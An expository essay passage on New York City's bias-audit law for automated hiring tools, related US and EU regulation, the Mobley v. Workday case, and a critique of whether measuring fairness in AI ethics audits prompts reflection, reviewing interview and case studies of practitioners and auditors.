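Under the law's data rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an audit can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that contributed its own records or has never used the tool before may rely on the combined audit, even if it has enough records for an audit of its own. DCWP says the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job.

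An employer with a poor ratio can publish a much better one by pooling its records with those of other employers. Suppose its tool selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.60. The vendor adds these records to those of 9,800 other applicants, half from each group, with selection rates of 50% for group A and 46% for group B. The pooled ratio is 0.91, and the employer can publish that figure without reporting its own. The published audits of pymetrics also pooled records from several employers.

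If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has set no standards for test data and has not defined "statistically significant", though the published summary must explain where the test data came from.

### How few employers published audits

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

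These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. An employer could also have sent its notices by email or posted its audit somewhere hard to find. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases from a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, the fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. A published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with worse results didn't publish them. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

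Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not cover all such software.

The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection of audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so no one could compare the two without a saved copy of the first. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data, so they had to leave it out.

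The audits that Gerchick and colleagues found often lacked demographic data or did not explain how the auditor had combined records. They show that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once the possible effects of missing demographic data are considered. They could not establish how many were, because that depends on how the tools treated the people whose groups are unknown. Their ten recommendations include a public repository, a standard machine-readable format, and a requirement to preserve old audits.

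### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

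Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 were actual violations. The review also could not measure how many other companies should have published an audit and did not, because researchers had identified the 32 companies by their published audits.

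DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. Of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also may not know that a tool has assessed them, especially if the employer has decided that the law does not apply and has sent no notice.

Accounts differ on whether DCWP could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. DCWP told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to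 set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division at DCWP. The agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. Law firms and audit consultancies have a commercial interest in warning employers about enforcement, but the extra resources could address one of the reasons DCWP gave for relying on complaints.

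New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not change the audit requirements for employers.

### Federal retreat and new state laws

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact (Executive Order 14281). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines in June 2026. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo from that month, apparently the same document, argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

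These actions affect what federal agencies do, but they do not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. However, applicants must now usually find the evidence and pay for experts without the EEOC's help, which makes it even harder to prove that there was a less discriminatory alternative.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to give this notice.

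New York State has amended its human rights law too. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the test under the amended law includes business necessity and whether a less discriminatory practice could have served the same need. An employer that does nothing after a poor audit could therefore comply with the city's audit law and still be liable under state law.

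Connecticut's new rules for hiring tools, due to take effect on 1 October 2027, require employers to disclose how they use a tool but do not require an audit. Using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. California has had a similar provision since October 2025, and its regulations also make the test results and the employer's response to them relevant to a claim.

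This gives employers a better reason to test than New York City's law does. An employer that publishes a poor ratio there mainly exposes itself to legal risk. In Connecticut or California, an employer that tests its tool and fixes a problem may have a stronger defence, while one that finds a problem and ignores it has created evidence against itself.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but lawmakers postponed its effective date in 2025.

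The European Union's AI Act classifies tools for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the tools so that people can oversee them. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

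### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about AI hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time.

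Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

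The case covers several things that New York City's audits leave out. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age or disability, and it makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit. A claim against the vendor could also address the possibility that its software rejects the same person at many employers, which no single employer's audit would reveal.

According to Mills, the case tests whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law as well. A separate lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates reports that companies compile about consumers. If that law covers AI-generated scores, applicants could gain rights to see and dispute information about themselves without having to show a disparity between groups.

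### The case against disparate-impact liability and the case for it

Opponents of disparate-impact liability say that unequal results are weak evidence of discrimination, because a neutral test can reveal differences between groups in education or experience that the employer did not cause. Executive Order 14281 argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces by it, and so undermines equal treatment of individuals. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether the doctrine is consistent with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

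Supporters of disparate impact claims reply that intent is often very hard to prove, as the workers who sued Duke Power found, and even harder when a model has learned its rules from data. Cen and colleagues note that disparate impact may be the only workable claim under Title VII against an automated tool, so without it, many applicants could have no legal way to challenge these tools.

Supporters can also point out that the law does not require equal results, since an employer can justify a disparity. The doctrine may help employers too, by giving them a reason to check whether a requirement predicts good work.

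The three-step test answers the objection about unequal results fairly well. It works less well against the objection about race-conscious decisions, because employers respond to the risk of a lawsuit as well as to the final judgment. Wright and colleagues observe that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for a ratio of 0.8 to avoid scrutiny. An employer could do this by dropping an irrelevant input, which would make the tool better for everyone, or by adjusting the tool until the ratio passes, and an audit could show the same ratio in both cases.

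## Why measuring fairness can satisfy a principle without prompting reflection

An employer that adjusts its hiring tool until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 may have thought very little about the tool itself. This may not matter much in a legal audit, but Ratti and Graves think it matters a great deal in an ethics audit.

### The argument step by step

Their criticism takes up little more than a paragraph of a paper mostly about medical AI and their own alternative. The criticism has six steps when written out in full.

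1. An ethics-based audit has two goals: to make sure that a tool accords with ethical principles, and to prompt its makers to reflect.
2. By measuring a tool's effects on protected groups, auditors can meet the first goal for one principle, fairness.
3. There are many fairness measures, and some of them exclude each other.
4. Nothing in the method tells auditors which measure to choose.
5. Auditors can therefore simply take the most convenient one.
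6. They often do so uncritically, which puts the second goal at risk.

Suppose the team behind the hiring tool wants to audit it. The team has no reliable records of which applicants were qualified, so it can't compare true-positive rates. It can compare selection rates, which require only the tool's recommendations and the applicants' groups. It calculates an impact ratio of 0.76, retrains the model and gets 0.82. The report is accurate, but the team chose its definition of fairness because of the data it had. Nobody discussed whether equal selection rates are what the employer owes applicants, or whether the employer should score recorded interviews at all.

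The third step is the least controversial, since it rests on the impossibility results. The others are more open to question.

### What the argument borrows

The fourth step comes from Fazelpour and Danks, who write that choosing between measures takes "philosophical arguments and considerations that fall outside of the narrow technical scope" of fair-ML. They add that developers cannot avoid this choice, because developers with different values almost always need different objective functions (the formulas that models are trained to optimise) and so almost never end up with the same model. In politics, by contrast, people with different values can often support the same policy. A team that disagrees about fairness therefore can't expect to build one tool that suits everybody.

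However, Fazelpour and Danks were writing about how developers reduce bias in models, not about audits. They say developers generally understand that they cannot resolve these value judgements by technical means, and often leave the choice of what to optimise to whoever requested the model. That person might think carefully about the choice even if the developer has not.

People who use a method may still make an argument that the method doesn't supply. A doctor can't learn from a bathroom scale what a patient ought to weigh, but doctors who use scales still discuss it with their patients. Ratti and Graves need evidence that people who measure fairness tend to skip the discussion, and they cite no study of how auditors choose.

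They cite two works as examples of the measurement approach, one of which is the paper that introduced Aequitas. The fourth step is not quite true of that toolkit, because it includes a fairness tree, a flowchart for choosing a measure. A user can still follow the flowchart as mechanically as a formula.

Ratti has since questioned the borrowed point himself. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates judging the purposes of AI systems against society's values from building given values into a system. (The third kind of AI ethics studies how AI systems and the communities that use them shape each other.) He leans towards a division of labour in which the first kind of ethicist sets the values and argues for them, and the second builds them into systems without also having to argue for them.

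This is a reasonable defence of fair-ML researchers, who could develop good formulas without being moral philosophers. It helps an auditor less, because the second goal of an ethics audit is to make designers reflect, and they don't if philosophers and regulators do all the reflecting for them. The defence also assumes that somebody has done the ethical reflection before the technical work begins, which nobody had in the example of the hiring team.

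### Whether measurement meets even the first goal

Ratti and Graves grant that measurement can show that a tool accords with fairness, but this is hard to reconcile with their third and fourth steps. Suppose the employer reports that its tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. The tool has equal true-positive rates, but it accords with fairness only if that is what fairness requires in hiring, which the method cannot establish. Another auditor could report that the same tool falls short because its impact ratio is 0.76.

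Ratti and Graves object to audits based on principles because people may mean different things by a word such as "autonomy". Fairness formulas made the disagreement over COMPAS more precise but did not resolve it.

Measurement can meet a narrower version of the first goal. Mökander and colleagues treat an ethics audit as a check against a baseline the organisation has set in advance. In their view, which definition of fairness an organisation applies matters less than whether it communicates the decision openly and justifies it publicly. The employer could explain why it thinks qualified people in each group should have the same chance of a recommendation and then show that they do, so anyone who disagreed would know exactly what to dispute.

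This is probably the best reply to Ratti and Graves, because it does not require anyone to settle what fairness is before building a tool. But the employer would have to reflect to write an honest justification, so the two goals are more closely connected than the six steps suggest. Measurement shows that a tool accords with fairness only if somebody has made a case for the measure, and an audit without that case meets neither goal. The justification should also come before the measurement, because an employer that first calculated ten measures could easily write a justification for one its tool had passed.

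Even with a good justification, the audit would cover only one principle. For example, an impact ratio does not show whether the recorded interviews invade applicants' privacy.

### Whether the failure is part of the method

The sixth step depends heavily on the word "uncritically". A team that compares several measures, consults the people affected and argues about the result has reflected while measuring fairness. So the argument shows that measurement does not guarantee reflection. But neither does copying out a list of principles or attending an ethics workshop, since a team can do either without thinking.

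Ratti and Graves think that measuring fairness is not enough on its own, but they do not think it rules out reflection. Their own procedure lets auditors use fairness measures, and they suggest that their capability-based approach could help people choose among them.

The history of discrimination research also suggests that this failure is not inherent in measurement. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) reviews the audit studies social scientists have run for decades, which use experiments to measure discrimination in housing and employment. These studies grew out of a strong social justice tradition, and researchers often ran them with the affected communities. Scholars have argued that the field later drifted from those aims. If they are right, researchers can measure discrimination with or without much reflection, and it may matter a lot who takes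 part.

The criticism is about measurement in particular only if measuring makes people more likely to stop thinking. Several writers have proposed reasons why it might.

### How numbers could crowd out discussion

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. When Widder asked which work they saw as a chore, the most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a system, including ethics questionnaires. On one team, the only woman, a machine-learning engineer, had worked out the release steps once and then had to do them for every product.

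Another engineer disliked filling in model cards, standard documents that describe a model and its limits, because the answers were "subjective" and someone else with the same model and data might answer differently. His team had automated much of the process, and he was not sure whether a person needed to answer the questions at all.

Two colleagues who give different answers to an ethical question have something to discuss. The engineer saw their disagreement as a defect to remove. Fairness measures appeal to auditors partly because they rule out such disagreement. This helps auditors show that a tool meets a standard, but it may also remove an opportunity to reflect.

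Widder argues that ethics work gains authority in technology companies when it looks quantitative and objective, and that concerns based on lived experience lack this authority. One participant, a woman of colour working on virtual reality, noticed that the system gave her white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for support for people with one hand, first citing papers on the benefits of diversity and then describing her own experience with the device. The company told her that nobody had asked for these features, and it made the hands grey.

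This case supports the thesis only partly, because the research papers did not persuade the company either. It may not have wanted to spend money on something paying customers had not requested. Widder also did not recruit a random sample, and a model card is not a fairness measure. The interviews make it plausible that numbers can displace discussion, but they cannot show how often this happens. Widder wants to keep measurement but calls for "humble technical practices", in which people who produce numbers make clear what the numbers leave out.

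In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He worried that audits can become rituals that reassure people simply by taking place, whatever the auditors were able to find out.

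Power describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies to AI. Organisations create measures of performance so that auditors have something to check. An account of his research written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These promised to examine whether policies worked, but in practice auditors tended to look at cost-efficiency and measurable outputs. Ethics audits could also focus on measurable outputs, because an auditor can check an impact ratio far more easily than whether a design team has thought about its tool.

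In *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), Power extends the worry to auditors themselves, warning that as auditing becomes algorithmic, they could become "de-skilled" curators of models they do not understand. He urges the profession to protect the conversations between people that are part of auditing. The essay is a set of provocations rather than a study, but the engineer who wondered whether software could complete his model cards imagined much the same future.

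The criticism by Ratti and Graves applies even when nobody games the measure. A team could measure honestly, publish an embarrassing result and still never discuss what its tool is for. This failure differs from the one described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that offers support only to students below a certain grade average, giving others a reason to let their grades fall. In auditing, Mökander and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests.

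Timing may also limit reflection. Yung-Hsuan Wu argues that most ethics-based audits start from fixed, abstract principles and come after developers have built the model. A team can measure a tool's effects only once it has a working version, and by then it has usually settled the tool's purpose and spent most of the budget. It can still retrain the model to change a fairness ratio, but abandoning recorded interviews would be much harder.

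Some of these problems affect principles as much as measures. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt criticised AI ethicists for borrowing from medical ethics. According to Ratti, his objection was that AI development is not a profession like medicine. Doctors have recognised duties to their patients, whereas developers usually answer to an employer and may never meet the applicants their tool scores. Turning a principle into a formula makes it more precise but does not give developers such duties.

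Ratti accepts this criticism of the analogy but defends principles against the charge that they are too vague to use. People are supposed to weigh principles against each other, not follow them like rules, and each community has to turn them into its own standards. A fairness measure could be one of those standards. On this view, the important reflection happens when people adopt the measure, and an auditor who applies it need not repeat that reflection every time.

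### How measurement can start a discussion

A surprising disparity can make people think when a list of principles has not. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project measured how well facial-recognition systems worked for people of different genders and skin types. Widder, who is otherwise wary of the authority of numbers, calls such documentation crucial and powerful. People have cited the project in testimony to the US Congress, and the disparity it found is probably one of the best-known examples of an ethical failure in AI.

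The health algorithm that predicted costs is an even better example of a fairness measure prompting reflection. Comparing Black and white patients led the researchers, and then the company, to reconsider what the tool should predict.

In both cases, though, the results were bad. A team has to explain a large gap, but it can move on after getting a ratio of 0.95. Measurement is therefore most likely to prompt reflection when a tool fails. Ratti and Graves's worry is most serious when a tool passes, which can happen even if the tool's purpose is doubtful.

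Conflict between fairness measures can also prompt reflection. Almost anyone can endorse fairness as a principle, and Mökander and colleagues observe that ethical guidelines often mask unresolved disputes about what such words mean. Formulas make these disputes harder to hide, because a manager who asks for both equal error rates and equal predictive values will usually have to decide which matters more. After the COMPAS dispute, researchers, lawyers and philosophers argued in detail about which errors a court should try to equalise. They could hardly have done so if both sides had only said they valued fairness.

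This reply takes the third step's point, that many measures conflict, as a reason to expect discussion. But it works only if people see the conflict. If the hiring team calculates only one ratio, it won't learn that other measures give a different result. Mökander and colleagues suggest that auditors assess how well an organisation has identified and communicated such trade-offs. The hiring team could be required to report at least two conflicting measures and explain why it prefers one. Other people could then criticise the explanation if it was poor.

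People can also reflect carefully and still miss a serious harm. A conscientious team could have discussed the health algorithm for a week and approved it, since predicting costs seemed reasonable. Ratti and Graves think developers should have asked which patients had the access to care that the prediction assumed. That question might well have made the team suspicious, but they would have needed medical records to confirm the suspicion. Mökander and colleagues make the general point that people need some way of finding out what a system does before they can ask whether it is ethical.

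These replies refute the view that measurement distracts from ethics, but they do not show that measurement is enough. Passing a single measure gives a team very little reason to think further, and that is when a company is most likely to advertise its audit.

### Legal and external audits

Ratti and Graves restrict their argument to internal audits and to what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics, which deals with what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. Hard ethics, by contrast, helps to shape the law itself.

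The argument therefore does not apply directly to the audits that New York City requires. The city has already chosen the groups and the formula, so any failure to reflect on that choice would be the lawmakers' rather than the auditor's. The city also bars anyone who helped develop the tool from auditing it, so the auditor is poorly placed to start a discussion among the developers.

A regulator may have good reasons to prefer measuring fairness. An official can check a ratio against records, apply the same test to every employer and impose a fine. Checking whether a discussion was sincere would be much harder, and a company could easily produce minutes of a meeting that changed nothing. Rejected applicants might also reasonably care more about whether the tool treated them fairly than about how thoughtful its designers were.

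This is a convincing defence of legal audits, provided that the required measure serves its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, warns about "audit washing". An audit can arguably comply with a badly designed standard, and gain credibility from it, without achieving what its writers wanted. The study mentions New York City's audits as a possible example. Such an audit would neither prompt reflection nor give the regulator much protection for applicants.

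The criticism is relevant again when a company presents a legal audit as proof of its ethics. The company is then claiming more than compliance, so Ratti and Graves can fairly ask who thought about the tool and what they decided. A legal formula may even encourage developers to treat fairness as settled. Mökander and colleagues similarly argue that auditing tools that cover only minimum requirements give organisations little incentive to do more.

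Gender Shades, a voluntary audit by outside researchers, exposed a disparity without needing the companies' designers to reflect, although publicity may have led some of them to do so.

### What would count as evidence

The fifth and sixth steps include claims about how people behave, which researchers could test. To test whether auditors often choose a measure uncritically, they could take a representative sample of internal audits and read what each team wrote before it saw any results. The claim would be wrong if most teams had compared several measures and given reasons that mentioned the people affected, and it would look right if most had used whatever their software calculated first. Researchers could also check whether users switch to the new default when a toolkit's makers change its default measure. Users who switched although their tools served the same purposes as before were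 probably choosing by convenience.

Researchers could test whether measuring fairness affects reflection by randomly assigning development teams to measure fairness, discuss the tool without measuring anything, do both, or do neither. Raters who did not know the teams' assignments could then record the ethical problems each team raised beyond any measured disparity, and the changes it made to its design.

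| Teams that only measure, compared with teams that do neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Raise fewer other problems and make fewer changes | Measurement crowds out reflection, which is a stronger claim than Ratti and Graves make |
| Show no meaningful difference | Measurement does not prompt reflection by itself, as they argue |
| Raise more other problems and make more changes | Measurement prompts reflection, contrary to their argument |

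Researchers should analyse passing and failing results separately, because finding a disparity may prompt a discussion that passing would not. Studying teams that both measure fairness and reflect on the principle would show whether something other than the measurement has to prompt that reflection.

Individual cases are much weaker evidence. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses the criticism that his own work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to pick cases because they show the effect being studied. Someone who collects examples of empty audits cannot tell from them how common such audits are. The favourable examples have the same weakness, since Gender Shades and the health algorithm are famous partly because they started a discussion, and audits that a team passed and then forgot get little attention.

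Reflection is also difficult to measure. Counting the concerns each team raises would put a team that listed 20 trivial ones ahead of a team that spent an afternoon on one and decided not to build the tool. If companies knew that raters were counting concerns, they could also write longer lists without thinking any harder.

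## What studies of practitioners and auditors show

Most research on whether measuring fairness makes people think more or less about ethics consists of interviews with developers and auditors, along with a few studies of single cases. The findings support the claim that people often choose fairness measures for convenience, but they offer much less support for the claim that measuring fairness makes people think less about ethics. One study suggests that measuring fairness makes beginners think more, though only about whether a model's results are fair.

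### How developers use fairness toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work try a fairness toolkit for the first time. Before an hour-long interview, each practitioner built a model to predict which students needed tutoring, using data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. During the interview, they explored two toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and used one of them to look for unfairness in their model while thinking aloud.

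Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive characteristic would imply. This fairly directly supports Ratti and Graves's claim that people take the most convenient measure, although these participants were developers, not auditors.

The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Sorting requires a cut-off, so these participants had to decide who counted as needing help. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

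Some of the shallow thinking came from the participants rather than the toolkits. While preparing their models, nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether other features could stand in for the ones they had dropped. But many participants knew they lacked expertise, and one said they would "definitely chat with education experts and legal experts" before building a real model.

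In an online survey accompanying the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. The preference for convenience may therefore have as much to do with deadlines and management as with the measures themselves. The survey is a rough guide at best, because only 21 people finished it.

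Deng and colleagues could not test whether a toolkit makes people less reflective, because every participant used one. They also acknowledge that the task gave participants little opportunity to ask whether a model was the right way to allocate tutoring.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closer to testing this. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten first worked on a task for a hospital that wanted to know whether machine learning could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a similar task for an insurer that wanted to predict who would make heavy use of medical services. Participants' brief was to investigate whether the idea was feasible, so they had some room to question it.

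Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed, sometimes superficially, how a model's results might be unfair and how fairness measures trade off against each other and against accuracy. One imagined running a quick check at work and finding "something there I didn't think of". But the researchers found no evidence that toolkits increased or reduced attention to other harms, such as a system having a harmful purpose. Ratti and Graves would expect roughly this result if measuring fairness does not by itself prompt wider reflection.

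Twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They applied every available measure without considering what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once some measure, often picked arbitrarily, reached a certain value. Six of the ten people new to fairness did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

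Participants disagreed about how toolkits affect people's thinking. One said that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies and that using a toolkit blindly would narrow a person's view. Another thought that the large number of options helped practitioners realise how difficult fairness is.

Conversation seemed to shape how participants approached fairness more than software did. The ten participants who had learned about fairness largely by talking to researchers or working in interdisciplinary teams all judged measures by how well they suited the case. Half of those who had learned the measures mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. Four participants who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not reflect on any harm during the interview. One newcomer said the interview as a whole had changed their perspective more than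 the toolkit had.

That comment also points to a weakness in the before-and-after comparison. By the second task, the newcomers had practised on a similar one and talked to a researcher for about an hour. No group did both tasks without the tutorial, so the change could have come from the practice or the conversation rather than the toolkit.

Reflection did not necessarily give participants any influence. They often said they could point out harms but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to use it.

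### What auditors concentrate on

Developers who use a toolkit are not necessarily conducting an audit. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries who carry out or coordinate ethics audits, between April and August 2022. Some audited their own employer's systems, and others worked for consultancies, start-ups or law firms.

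These audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. They focused heavily on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected less technical principles. The researchers attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. The audits also tended to lack robust involvement of affected people and other stakeholders, external reporting, and any measure of success.

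The last of these gaps is the most relevant to reflection, because nobody can tell whether an audit made a tool's designers think unless someone checks what it achieved. The narrow focus on bias is less clearly an obstacle to reflection, since an auditor could discuss bias with a design team at length and with care. These findings come from auditors' accounts of their own work, but auditors have little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

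Schiff and colleagues compare these audits with the older business ethics audit, in which a company examines whether its employees follow its code of conduct. Companies often keep the results private because the purpose is to improve behaviour internally. Schiff and colleagues think regulation is moving AI ethics audits away from this model and towards that of the financial audit. If they are right, reflection by the people who build AI tools may become less central to the audits.

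*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in audits under New York's audit law, and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's website, the research questions covered the practical parts of a bias audit, the relationships and incentives that make auditing effective, and the auditors' experiences. The study therefore mainly examines whether the compliance system works, rather than whether it makes designers reflect.

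Some auditors seem aware that they have a choice of fairness measures and do not simply adopt one uncritically. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure suits the context among the obstacles auditors frequently face, along with restricted access to data and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

### An audit built around open questions

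Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. They joined meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The company, which had more than 76,000 employees, had published its own ethical principles for AI in November 2020, and an outside firm assessed its practices against them in late 2021. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI and examined selected projects in depth, but did not test any models or inspect any code.

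The auditors asked open questions instead of using yes-or-no checklists. They asked how and why staff had built particular systems, and what evidence could show that a system was fair. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed different ways to measure a model's properties, because this challenged the assumptions behind words such as "fairness". They concluded that measures in such audits serve mainly to "spark ethical deliberation", inform design choices and make a system's values visible.

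This is the best evidence in these studies that fairness measures can start a discussion. But the staff debated measures without calculating any, so the case does not show how a team behaves once its model has passed.

Staff reactions varied. One employee said that working with the company's own ethics and governance team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways". Another could not see what questions about assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. A third sometimes had to remind colleagues that they were doing the work because it was right, not because an audit was coming. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, but staff in parts of the company still did not know about the document explaining how to apply them.

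No one at the company could answer some questions. When a meeting turned to the data behind one system, an employee said that an external partner held it and that requests to see it had failed. Staff can hardly reflect on how a system might treat people unfairly if they do not know what data it was trained on.

The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure its effect on the company's AI systems, so it is unclear whether the discussions changed any of them. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered the money and both researchers describe the work as independent.

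### What members of the public notice

People with no technical training can also raise ethical questions about a system when prompted. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people (the demographic breakdown covers 130) to judge 13 government decision systems, such as those for prioritising public housing applicants and detecting immigration fraud. The researchers recruited participants online and excluded anyone who failed two questions about a short video on AI bias.

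Each person judged up to three systems from written descriptions. They considered what each system might overlook, how serious a mistake would be, which groups it might harm, and which group its developers should put first. The researchers showed them how with sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy production. Their ratings rose with the researchers' own five-point ratings of how much harm each system could do, but only by 0.14 points for each step. On that trend, the most and least harmful systems would differ by little more than half a point.

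In 81.5% of the responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of these groups. When the researchers considered age relevant, participants missed it more than half the time. A similar panel might therefore miss age bias in hiring tools, which matters because at least one recent audit found that language models penalised older applicants more than any group defined by race or sex.

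Their general views on fairness were somewhat inconsistent. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things. At least about four in ten must have agreed with both statements.

Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between the groups people thought a system might harm and the groups they wanted developers to prioritise. These differences could be due to chance, since none is larger than 1.52 in standardised units and the usual threshold for a notable difference is about 2.

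The researchers acknowledge that Eric's example may have steered participants towards concerns about inequality, and that participants may not have had a personal stake in the systems they judged. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, recommends involving the people a system is most likely to harm, and paid volunteers on a website may not be those people. That survey and the interviews with auditors suggest that audits often lack the people best placed to question a tool's purpose.

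### The missing comparison

Each of these studies covers only part of the four-group experiment described earlier.

| Study | Did people measure fairness? | Did anyone prompt ethical discussion? | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | No, beyond asking people to think aloud | Nothing |
| Balayn and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the interviews | Ten people before and after a tutorial, and people with different experience |
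| Mökander and Floridi | No, but they discussed measures | Yes, through the auditors' questions | Nothing |
| Jackson and colleagues | No | Yes, through set questions | Reactions to different systems |

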